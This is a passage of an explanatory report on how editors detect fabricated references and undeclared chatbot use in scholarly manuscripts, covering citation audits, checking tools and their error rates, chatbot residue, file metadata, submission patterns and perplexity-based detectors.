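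Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders and checked all 176 references. Thirty-five (19.9%) did not exist. The share was 6% for major depressive disorder, which has a very large literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

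An invented reference can be hard to spot. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, an analysis for the journal *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one that credits a nonexistent article on single-session mental health treatments to Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on such treatments, and the other two have written papers with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, the page range is plausible, and the DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article, begins the way that journal's DOIs do.

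How often a chatbot fabricates references depends heavily on the model. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on computer science topics and found rates from 14% to 95%. Search tools for researchers, such as Consensus and Elicit, retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from tools of this kind and concluded that they almost never fabricate. These tools still copy small errors from the index they search.

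### Ordinary errors and fabrications

Systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Most are typing or copying mistakes, such as a wrong year, a misspelled surname, a missing subtitle, or a preprint cited as a journal article. Readers can usually still find the cited work.

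Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, use "Deep learning", a *Nature* article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, to show the difference between a flawed citation and a hallucinated one. Their company, GPTZero, sells a text detector and a reference checker. Their flawed example misspells the title as "Deep leaning" and shortens a first name. Their hallucinated example credits "Samuel LeCun Jackson" and a journal called *Science & Nature*. They also treat missing or added co-authors as signs of an LLM, which is riskier because people often leave out names.

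In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined references in computing education papers published since 2021 and coded 828 whose listed authors seemed not to match the publisher's record. The author list was wrong in 225 cases, most often because a name was missing. In another 229, the printed reference was correct and the error was in the publisher's database.

A reference counted as fabricated only if it contained demonstrably false details and repeated searches found no matching publication. Of 464 candidates, 30 met this standard. They appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. Thirteen were entirely invented, and the other 17 paired a real title with at least some false authors. Seven of those 17 also listed at least one correct author.

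Hybrid references complicate the count because they use the title of a real work but describe a work that does not exist. Denny and colleagues count hybrids as fabricated, but studies that only compare titles miss them.

### The check, step by step

The check starts by parsing each reference into authors, title, venue, year and identifier. This is error-prone with PDFs, because extracting the text can remove spaces and mix in fragments of tables. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs led to no existing work. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files. The first audit had counted 939 phantoms. Of these, 731 matched references in the source files, and none was fabricated. The software had joined DOIs to the text after them, and had extracted no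 citations at all from 16 of the papers. The corrected audit, published in November, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers that the first audit had failed to read. An editor can avoid most of these errors by asking authors for the bibliography file.

The next step is to look up the DOI or PubMed number and see which work it belongs to. A working link isn't enough. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, 21 of the 33 fabricated references that had a DOI linked to real but unrelated articles. Real references can fail this step too: İlter found 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier, compared with 13 fabrications. Some fakes pass, since two of the 13 had the correct arXiv number of the paper whose title and authors they distorted. Many books, theses and reports have no identifier, so this step can't test them.

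The software then compares the cited title with the title on record. A common way to score their similarity is to count the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, divide by the length of the longer one, and subtract the result from 1. Identical titles score 1, and "Deep leaning" scores 0.92 against "Deep learning". Xu and colleagues accept anything above 0.9, because only 0.4% of real references scored 0.9 or lower in their tests.

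A missing subtitle lowers the similarity score far more than a typo does. A citation of Denny and colleagues' paper as *Testing Our Foundations*, without its subtitle, would score 0.2. İlter's revised software therefore also compares titles in segments, and looks up the original titles of preprints whose authors later renamed them. A fabrication can also look like a minor error if its title resembles a real one, and eight of İlter's 13 fabrications counted as partial matches for this reason. Comparing authors should expose hybrids, but İlter's automated comparison flagged only two of nine.

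If a reference is still unconfirmed, the software searches for it in PubMed and several broader databases. Crossref holds records of works whose publishers register DOIs with it. OpenAlex is an open index that also covers works without a Crossref DOI, and Google Scholar has the broadest coverage. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references and found no match for 4.9% in OpenAlex or a similar index, Semantic Scholar. After an LLM removed entries that were not academic works, 2.33% remained, and a second attempt at reading the titles reduced this to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

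Google Scholar also lists works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. A fabricated reference can get an entry if several authors copy it, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries are increasing. They also accepted a title as valid if there was consistent evidence that several papers had cited it, so a widely copied fabrication could pass their check.

Most references that the databases can't confirm are honest. İlter examined 326 of them by hand and found that 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar documents, while another 19 were real papers missing from the indexes. In its review of the 2026 submissions, the machine-learning conference ICLR gives the example of a paper with a non-English title that the citing authors had translated (ICLR, 2026). Scholars who rely on archives, books or literature in other languages will therefore get more false flags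 than those who cite recent English-language articles.

A person has to check whatever the software flags. *Nature*'s reporters followed the link, searched the web for the title, and looked in the archive of the cited journal. The archive search often settles the question. Denny and colleagues exposed one hybrid partly because no paper in the cited proceedings starts on page 974. If the archive is unavailable, the checker should record the reference as unresolved. The work is slow. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to review 2,530 flagged citations, of which 739 were invalid.

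### How well the tools work

Several free tools automate everything except the human review. Abbonato (2026) describes one of them in *CheckIfExist*, which queries Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex within seconds. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested it and four others on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, including wrong DOIs, wrong venues and fabrications.

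| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |

RefChecker has a recall of 97%, but it flagged half of the sound references. The tool with the fewest false alarms still flagged 28% of them. A manuscript with 40 sound references would therefore get between 11 and 30 false flags, depending on the tool. The test covered only three documents, and some tools suit particular formats (HalRef expects the layout of one family of conferences), so a well-configured tool might do better. But these error rates are too high to justify rejecting a paper on a tool's output alone.

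### The Lancet audit

The largest audit of individual references appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined open-access papers in PubMed Central from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They examined 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), but could verify only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier.

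For each of these, the software retrieved the record behind the identifier and compared it with the printed reference. It filtered out harmless discrepancies, then searched for the remaining mismatched works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A work found under another identifier counted as a reference error, and one not found in any of the four counted as fabricated.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025, then to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

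The audit found 56.9 fabricated references for every 10,000 papers in early 2026, while one in 277 papers, or about 36 per 10,000, contained at least one. Affected papers therefore had an average of 1.6 fabricated references each. The 12-fold rise in many headlines also refers to the number of fabricated references, which went from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

The audit's reported accuracy of 91% is its precision, the share of references flagged as fabricated that really are fabricated. If 91% holds throughout, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are real works. Topaz and colleagues did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the check catches. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that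 the method had been validated on 500 records but that considerable detail was missing. Coincidentally, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

The audit probably missed many fabrications because it left out 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier, and a reference to a non-existent paper is unlikely to have a valid one. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article described a 2025 materials science paper, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine fabricated references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The commenter also suggested that publishers' software, rather than authors, adds many of the identifiers and sometimes gives a fake reference a real paper's identifier. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would explain how fabricated references get valid identifiers.

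Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit in February, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. The letter had not yet appeared, so the figure mostly shows how rarely publishers had found the problem themselves.

### Nature's sample and the arXiv study

Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference checking to publishers, to examine a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn in equal numbers from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The company's tool ranked the publications by how many references had serious problems and how closely those problems resembled the errors in 20,000 papers it had generated with AI. The reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65, at least one reference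 pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and 13 remained unclear.

If the rate of 65 in 4,000 (1.6%) holds for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference, though this is a rough estimate. The tool also flagged some risk in a few hundred publications that nobody checked by hand, which suggests that the true number is higher. However, the reporters could confirm only that a work was missing, not who or what had invented it.

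Zhao and colleagues estimated hallucinated references in aggregate, without judging individual ones. In 2.5 million papers, they measured the share of references that matched nothing in the databases, and treated the stable share before ChatGPT as the normal rate of typos, parsing failures and unindexed works. Their estimate of hallucinated references is the excess over this rate, by the same logic as excess vocabulary. In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for the social sciences and law. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 across the four collections, assuming that the trend up to August continued.

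They also found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024, later than the first wave of chatbot prose, and that most affected papers had a few unmatched references among many good ones. Peer review removed few of these references. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% were still there in the published version.

### What the conferences found

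GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and published a list of 100 hallucinated citations that its staff had verified by hand. Shmatko and colleagues put the number of affected papers at 51 in their text and 53 in the heading of their list. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Some of the references should have been easy to spot, with authors such as "Firstname Lastname" or arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX". Others had plausible names and page numbers but cited papers that don't exist.

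A month earlier the company had found 50 such citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026. ICLR then had GPTZero screen its submissions. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for human review, and the programme chairs said that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. ICLR reports that at least three people examined each of these papers, that the chairs desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, and that authors could appeal. ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for various violations, but the chairs would not tell *Nature* how many of those rejections were for references.

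ACL, a leading conference on language processing, ran its check on the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026. It found non-existent references in more than 100 papers and withdrew their acceptance, though the authors could resubmit through the normal process. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) had found that the number of papers with such references at ACL and two related conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

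### Why the estimates differ

The percentages are hard to compare because each study counts something different.

| Source | What was examined | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers from 2025, only references with a PubMed identifier | 0.22% of papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | 2025 publications from five large publishers | 1.6% of publications |
| Xu and colleagues | 2025 papers at eight AI and security conferences | 1.6% of papers |
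| Shmatko and colleagues | Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2025 papers at three language-processing conferences | 2.6% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% of references |

The last row uses the smallest unit but implies one of the highest rates. A typical paper in the Lancet audit had 39 references that the software could check, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is about 20 times higher.

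Much of this gap probably comes from references without a PubMed identifier, which Topaz and colleagues left out. They also counted a reference only after it had failed several tests. Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched reference above the baseline, so their estimate would rise if authors began citing more unindexed material after 2022, even if no chatbot was involved. The true rate may therefore lie between the two figures, though neither study establishes it.

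Figures for submissions are higher than those for published papers because editors and reviewers have not yet screened the submissions. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that the journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. That is only one journal in one month, but an editor choosing a base rate should give more weight to figures from submissions than to any row in the table.

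### What a fabricated reference proves

A confirmed fabrication proves that none of the authors looked up the work before submitting, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the paper. Edward Tian of GPTZero estimated that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers showed heavy AI use or were probably AI-generated, as Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*.

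There is strong evidence that LLMs caused the overall rise. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts had more LLM-style wording, and Denny and colleagues found no fabrications in papers from before 2025. But a chatbot can corrupt a reference without writing any of the paper. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that authors may have given an LLM a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the citation. After GPTZero published its list, one research team said that the reference in its paper had gone wrong when it was generated, and supplied the real article it had meant to cite.

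A similar mistake led to a correction in the *International Dental Journal*. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an alert about a citation to work he did not recognise. The citation was a distorted reference to his own preprint, with *Nature* given as the journal. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the citation came from an LLM and that the authors had inadvertently added it while drafting.

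An author who never uses a chatbot can still cite a nonexistent work by copying a fabricated reference from a published paper. Xu and colleagues cite research from before chatbots that found authors often copy references from other papers without reading the originals, and that some of the cited works did not exist. In their own survey, 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in ready-made bibliography entries without checking them.

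Paper mills are a more serious explanation. Topaz and colleagues found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. In another paper, 18 of 30 references were fake. Patterns like these justify examining the data and the authorship, but a single bad reference in an otherwise sound list does not. A person could also make up a reference without a chatbot, but Resnik and Hosseini know of no reported case and think it is rare (*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, 2026).

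Editors don't need to know how a fabricated reference got into a paper if their rule covers the reference itself. ACL applied its rule to non-existent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", and arXiv's one-year ban covers hallucinated references as a sign of unchecked AI output. The cause matters more for a misconduct charge, which usually requires intent or recklessness. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with one or two fabricated references probably contained honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked a chatbot's output.

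A reference list in which every work exists is weak evidence that the authors wrote the paper themselves, because a chatbot connected to a search tool can produce one, and an author can run a free checker before submitting. Such a list also doesn't show that the cited works support the text. Zhao and colleagues think papers more often cite real works for claims they don't make than cite invented works, and someone has to read the cited work to find this kind of error.

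## Traces left in the text, the file and the submission record

Some manuscripts contain direct evidence of who wrote the prose, which a fabricated reference doesn't provide. An editor can read this evidence without a statistical classifier. The strongest is chatbot residue, meaning words addressed to the chatbot's user, or text from its interface, that an author leaves in by mistake. Data stored in the file and patterns in an author's submissions are weaker evidence, and habits of style are the weakest.

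### Chatbot residue

Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labelled "Regenerate response" under each answer, and people who copied the answer sometimes copied the label too. In 2023 Cabanac searched papers for this label and for stock chatbot phrases, and posted the finds on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. By the time Retraction Watch covered the search, it had found more than 30 papers with the button label and nine containing "As an AI language model". The count of more than 30 excludes papers in predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee.

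One of the papers, on cleaning contaminated soil, had the label at the end of a methods section. It appeared in a Springer Nature journal that charged readers 40 euros for the article. The publisher said it was "carefully investigating the issue in line with COPE best practice" and retracted the article in 2024. The retraction notice referred to nonstandard phrases and did not mention AI.

Retraction Watch's running list, *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*, also draws on Cabanac's search strategy. It has 92 numbered entries for papers, plus two peer reviews and one author's reply to reviewers. The 92 entries include preprints and theses as well as journal articles, and one article is listed twice.

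Glynn's website Academ-AI is larger. It covers journal articles, conference papers and books, but not preprints or theses. Glynn identifies suspect texts by phrases that strongly suggest a chatbot, and the site highlights these in each quoted passage. Readers can report a paper or contact Glynn to dispute a listing. eDiscovery Today's *AI Use in Academic Papers* (2025) counted 772 entries on 27 August 2025, made up of 633 journal articles, 111 conference papers and 28 books or chapters. The engineering society IEEE had the most of any publisher, with 90, and Elsevier had 34. These totals aren't adjusted for how much each publisher publishes, so they don't show which is more careless.

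For *As of My Last Knowledge Update*, Strzelecki (2025) searched Google Scholar for typical ChatGPT phrases and kept only papers that neither mentioned ChatGPT nor declared using it. Science in Poland reports that the label of a ChatGPT button alone turned up more than a hundred times. When Strzelecki narrowed the search to journals in the top half of Scopus by citation score, he still found 89 papers.

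Excluding papers that mention ChatGPT removes most of the false alarms from phrase searches. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024) reports a search of research articles published since ChatGPT's release. Ten contained "Certainly, here is", but eight of those were about ChatGPT, as were four of the six with "as of my last knowledge update". All three with "I don't have access to real-time data" were about ChatGPT or AI in general. In total, 15 of the 19 hits were false alarms. Some of the phrases also occurred before chatbots, mostly in dialogue quoted by qualitative studies. Anyone who reads the sentence in context can spot both kinds of false alarm in a minute, so the false-positive rate after a human check should be very low, although nobody seems to have measured it.

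Raw counts are much less reliable. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* found "as of my last knowledge update" once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022. But ChatGPT was public for only the last month of 2022, so either the databases misdated many papers or the magazine printed the wrong year. The search also could not filter out studies of AI models.

### What residue proves

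Leftover chatbot phrases prove that someone pasted a chatbot's answer into the manuscript. Whether that broke a rule depends on what the person had asked for, which the wording sometimes shows. A paper in Elsevier's *Surfaces and Interfaces* opened its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", a reply to a request to write one. A paper on vehicle networks included an offer of more specific insights if the reader supplied "additional details or context", which a chatbot would be unlikely to add if it had only corrected someone's grammar.

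The label "Regenerate response" in a paper doesn't show what the user asked ChatGPT to do. In a correction to a paper in the journal *Toxins*, the researchers explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some newly added text and had missed the label in their haste. Their explanation may well be true, so an editor who treats the label as proof that a chatbot drafted the text goes too far. The difference matters because some journals exempt AI-polished text from disclosure.

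Chatbots that search the web mark their sources with internal codes. The interface turns these codes into clickable links, but they can appear as strings of letters and numbers when someone copies the text. These strings are as strong a sign of chatbot use as the button label. Asterisks around a phrase are weaker evidence. Chatbots use them to mark bold type, but so do many programmers. Placeholder data, such as a table cell reading "insert value here", may come from a chatbot that had no results to report or from a co-author's oversight. Some journals' manuscript templates also contain placeholder names like "Firstname Lastname".

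Residue is often most useful as a reason to check the rest of the paper. In a *PLOS ONE* article on blended learning, the button label appeared in the reference list. The editors checked the whole list, found that 18 of the 76 references seemed not to exist, and retracted the article. Reviewers, copy-editors and typesetters had missed them.

When Academ-AI held about 500 examples, publishers had changed only 15 of the articles (3%). They had retracted six, formally corrected five, and edited five without any notice (one article was edited silently and corrected later). The formal notices took a median of 104 days. Only one of the five corrections brought the article into line with the journal's own disclosure policy. Glynn told Bradford that publishers could be quicker to retract papers with clear improper use of AI. Because some publishers edit silently, anyone who finds residue should save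 a dated copy of the page before writing to the journal.

### Why residue is rare

Leftover chatbot text reaches publication only if the author pastes it without reading it and every co-author, reviewer and editor also misses it. The Scholarly Kitchen's search for three telltale phrases found four suspicious articles out of about 5.7 million, or 0.00007%. Methods that don't rely on such oversights give far higher figures. Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimated in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of philosophy papers published in 2026 involve some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detector and the false-positive threshold.

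Recall can be roughly estimated for the early period. Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, estimated from marker words that at least 60,000 papers published in 2023 may have used an LLM, according to Scientific American. Retraction Watch's list had 77 entries in March 2024. Even if all 77 dated from 2023, the list would have included about one in 800 of those papers. Gray's figure includes polishing that journals allow, so recall for real breaches could be several times higher, but it would still be tiny.

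Searching for residue therefore catches only careless authors. Someone who pastes in a whole introduction and then proofreads it leaves none, and a paper mill can search for the known phrases before it submits. Publicizing the phrases helps these authors more than it helps editors, because deleting "As an AI language model" takes a second and leaves any invented facts in place. The traces also go out of date. ChatGPT no longer has a button with the old label, so a search for that label now mostly finds papers from 2023.

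### Metadata in the file

Software stores information about a document that readers don't normally see. Editors can examine more of it than readers can, because authors usually submit a Word file or LaTeX source (the code from which many scientific papers are typeset) and readers get a PDF that has lost most of it. The descriptions of the checks below are based on how the software works, since no published test seems to give a false-positive rate or a recall for any of them on manuscripts.

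**Tracking parameters.** Website owners add tags to links to see where their visitors come from. When ChatGPT cites a web page, it often adds a "utm_source" tag naming ChatGPT to the link, and authors who copy the link copy the tag. In a reference list, the tag is good evidence that the link passed through ChatGPT. The author may still have written the prose without it, having used ChatGPT only to find sources or received the link from a colleague who did. Elsevier asks authors to declare such searches, but other publishers may not. Authors can remove the tag by deleting the end of the link, or avoid it by citing the DOI. The tag can survive conversion to PDF, sometimes only in the address behind a clickable title and not in the printed text.

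**Unusual characters.** Computers store several kinds of space that look alike or nearly alike. In 2025 users noticed that some of OpenAI's models put narrow no-break spaces, which keep two items on one line, where most people would type an ordinary space. Many people took these for a deliberate watermark, but unusual characters also have ordinary uses. French typography puts narrow no-break spaces before some punctuation marks, and scientific style uses thin spaces to group digits. Zero-width characters, which take up no room, are part of normal spelling in Persian and several Indian scripts, and web pages use them to control line breaks. An author who pastes from any of these sources will import them. Find-and-replace removes such characters, and extracting text from a PDF may remove them or add others. A search for them is therefore most useful for locating pasted passages, which an editor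 can then ask about.

**Document properties.** A Word file records the author's name, the dates of creation and last change, the number of saves and the total editing time in minutes. Suppose a 7,000-word manuscript has an editing time of 11 minutes. Typing it at 40 words a minute would take 175 minutes, so nobody typed it in that file. But honest authors often draft in Google Docs or another program and then paste the text into the journal's template. A co-author who assembles everyone's sections also produces a short editing time. A long editing time doesn't show that someone typed the text either, because the total rises while the file is open, even if nobody is working on it.

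Chatbots usually produce Word files by running code, which can leave a more specific trace. The popular programming library python-docx starts from a template whose author field contains the library's name and whose creation date is in 2013. Researchers who generate reports with their own python-docx scripts get the same values. Anyone can edit or clear these properties, and copying the text into a new file replaces them. Dated drafts are a better record, which matters most when an honest author has to answer an accusation.

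LaTeX source can contain comments that don't appear in the typeset paper. A comment that explains to "you" how to adapt a table is leftover chatbot output, and authors who proofread only the PDF will miss it. arXiv lets anyone download the source of most of its papers, so readers can look for these comments themselves.

**Image provenance records.** The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for recording how an image was made. Software that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record of what created or edited the image, and a later change to the image or the record breaks the signature. OpenAI and Adobe attach these records to images from their generators. An intact, signed record that names an image generator is about the strongest evidence of its use that a file can contain.

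However, the checker has to read the record, because its presence alone does not prove misuse. Some cameras attach one to ordinary photographs, and editing software may add one when a picture is cropped. A record of AI generation may also belong to a decorative drawing that the authors declared. Screenshots remove these records, as do many format conversions and uploads, so most figures have none by the time they reach a typeset article. Readers needed no metadata to spot the best-known case, an article in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* with a drawing of an anatomically impossible rat. The journal retracted the article within three days.

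### Patterns across submissions

A manuscript that looks normal on its own can look odd beside others. Editors look for many papers by one person in a short time, papers that share a template, and author identities that don't fit the work.

Solo authorship has become harder to interpret. It means little in mathematics, where Contaldi found it common and growing. A burst of solo papers across unrelated subjects is more suspicious, since few people can collect original data on soil, tumours and tax policy in one month. In theoretical fields, though, a researcher may be clearing a backlog or publishing the chapters of a thesis. A burst may justify asking for data or an account of who did what, but it can't show that a chatbot wrote the papers. arXiv's limit on submissions per person doesn't require such proof.

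Templates still help editors detect paper mills, even though chatbots let mills vary the wording. An editor can compare the papers' content, looking for the same analysis with one gene or survey question swapped, the same sequence of figures, or identical numbers in two tables. Such matches point to a shared origin and are often serious whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. They usually emerge only when someone looks across a whole journal. Cabanac and another volunteer investigator, Alexander Magazinov, had found dozens of suspicious papers in the journal that published the soil article and had warned its editor the year before. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that a mill, not the named authors, might be behind the soil paper.

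Publishers share some of this work. Through the STM Association's Integrity Hub, they can check, among other things, whether someone has sent the same manuscript to several journals at once. Some large publishers also have their own software that screens for signs of paper mills. Publishers have reason to keep the details secret, because mills would adapt, but this means outsiders can't judge the tools. There seems to be no independent test of their recall or false-positive rate on manuscripts with a known history. Until there is one, a flag from such a tool should start an inquiry but shouldn't be given as a reason in a rejection letter.

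Identity problems are the pattern most likely to hurt innocent people. An email address that doesn't match the institution, or an author with no record in the field, can indicate a purchased place on the author list or a stolen name. *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing* (Joelving and Singh Chawla) describes a researcher named Shaaban whose name someone else had used to submit papers. Shaaban expected the retraction to stay on the record, where people might hold it against the real author without reading the reasons. An editor who doubts an identity should therefore write to the person at an address found independently, not the one on the submission form.

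The author may also be an outsider. Brandon Yates, a composer without a physics degree, published a paper on theoretical physics in 2026, and Retraction Watch covered the criticism that followed in *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026). Yates had used AI without declaring it. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (2026), Yates says that the submission form had no field for AI use and that the publisher's rule was at least three web pages away from the submission guidelines. By Yates's account, the dispute had nothing to do with whether the paper was correct and was "entirely about who I was as a person". That is one side of the story, but even on the critics' side, only the missing declaration, not the missing degree, was evidence of a breach. An editor could have asked Yates about it in the same words they would use with a professor.

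A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report about the soil paper suggested going beyond checks on individual identities and quarantining every submission from China. Screening by country would put much of the burden on people who had done nothing wrong.

### Stylistic tells

Readers who see a lot of chatbot prose start to recognise it. Gray told Scientific American that "you get a feel for the style", and Noichl began the philosophy study after noticing what seemed to be an "AI smell" in recent papers. Both then counted signs of it across thousands of papers, which is the right way to use such an impression. It is weak evidence against any one author, even when it rests on the most notorious words.

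"Delve" appeared 349 times in PubMed's records in 2020 and 2,847 times in 2023. Even if chatbots caused the whole increase, about one in eight of the 2023 uses would have appeared without them, so an editor who took the word as proof of chatbot use would have wrongly accused roughly one in eight of the authors who used it. In the other cases, the word could not show whether a chatbot had polished the abstract or generated it. PubMed adds well over a million records a year, so the check would also have missed nearly everyone who used a chatbot.

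The word is probably weaker evidence now that some authors avoid it and others may have started using it themselves. The one-in-eight figure is an average over all authors and can be badly wrong for a particular person. Somebody who wrote "delve" in three papers before November 2022 is likely to write it again, and an editor can look those papers up in a few minutes.

The em dash is even weaker evidence of chatbot use. Writers used it heavily long before chatbots did, Microsoft Word creates one automatically when someone types two hyphens between words, and copy-editors add them to suit a house style. People who want to hide their chatbot use can ask for text without dashes, so a rule of thumb about dashes tends to flag authors who did not know that dashes were treated as a sign of it.

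### Five findings in one manuscript

Suppose a journal requires authors to declare any AI drafting but not AI language polishing. A single author submits a 7,000-word survey study and declares no AI use. An editor finds the following traces, invented for this example and ranked by what they prove.

| Finding | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The discussion contains "If you share the response rate, I can make this paragraph more specific" | Someone pasted a chatbot's answer, almost certainly to a request for content | How much else the chatbot wrote |
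| 2. Two links in the reference list carry ChatGPT's tag | The links passed through ChatGPT | Whether any of the prose did |
| 3. The Word file has an editing time of 11 minutes | Nobody typed the text in this file | Where and how the author wrote it |
| 4. The author sent the journal three other solo papers that week | The author submits a lot at once | Whether the author did the research |
| 5. The text has 23 em dashes and two uses of "delve" | Almost nothing about this author | Nearly everything |

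The first finding conflicts with the declaration, so the editor has enough reason to write to the author, quote the sentence and ask how it got there. The editor also has reason to check every reference and ask for the survey data, since a chatbot that lacked the response rate may have lacked other results too.

Without the first finding, the other four aren't enough to make a case, because one honest habit can produce several of them. A recent graduate might turn thesis chapters into four papers, write them in Google Docs, paste each into the journal's template, look for newer sources with ChatGPT, and have a chatbot polish the English, which this journal allows. That would explain the second through fifth findings. The editor could reasonably check the references, and could ask about the links if the journal's rule covers AI searches.

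If the only leftover text in the discussion is "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, it would still prove that the author had pasted in ChatGPT's output. But at a journal that doesn't require authors to disclose AI polishing, an author who had used ChatGPT only to polish the paragraph could honestly have declared no AI use. The editor would need to see the draft from before the polishing to know whether the author had broken the rule.

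## How a text detector reaches its score

Most manuscripts that chatbots helped to write contain no leftover chatbot phrases, so an editor who suspects one can judge it only by its prose. A detector gives that prose a score, and the meaning of the score depends on how the detector works and how it handles documents too long to classify at once.

### Measuring how predictable the words are

An LLM writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one of the likelier ones. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Software can run the same calculation on a finished text and look up how probable each word was, given the words before it. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of n words it is

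perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Suppose a sentence begins "The cover crops kept the soil". Here are two possible endings, with invented probabilities:

| Ending | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| moist throughout the summer | 0.25, 0.125, 0.5, 0.25 | 1/256 | 4 |
| damp well into August | 0.05, 0.04, 0.5, 0.1 | 1/10,000 | 10 |

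A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, each word was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words. Chatbots favour likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a chatbot wrote the text. The original GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies through the text.

A detector that relies on perplexity alone makes some obvious mistakes. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), from the company that makes the Pangram detector, gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which looks machine-written because it is in LLMs' training data and so its words are highly predictable. A formulaic methods section could have a milder version of the same problem. The detector can also mistake chatbot text for human writing when a user asks about an odd subject, because the answer contains unusual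 words and the detector doesn't have the prompt that explains them.

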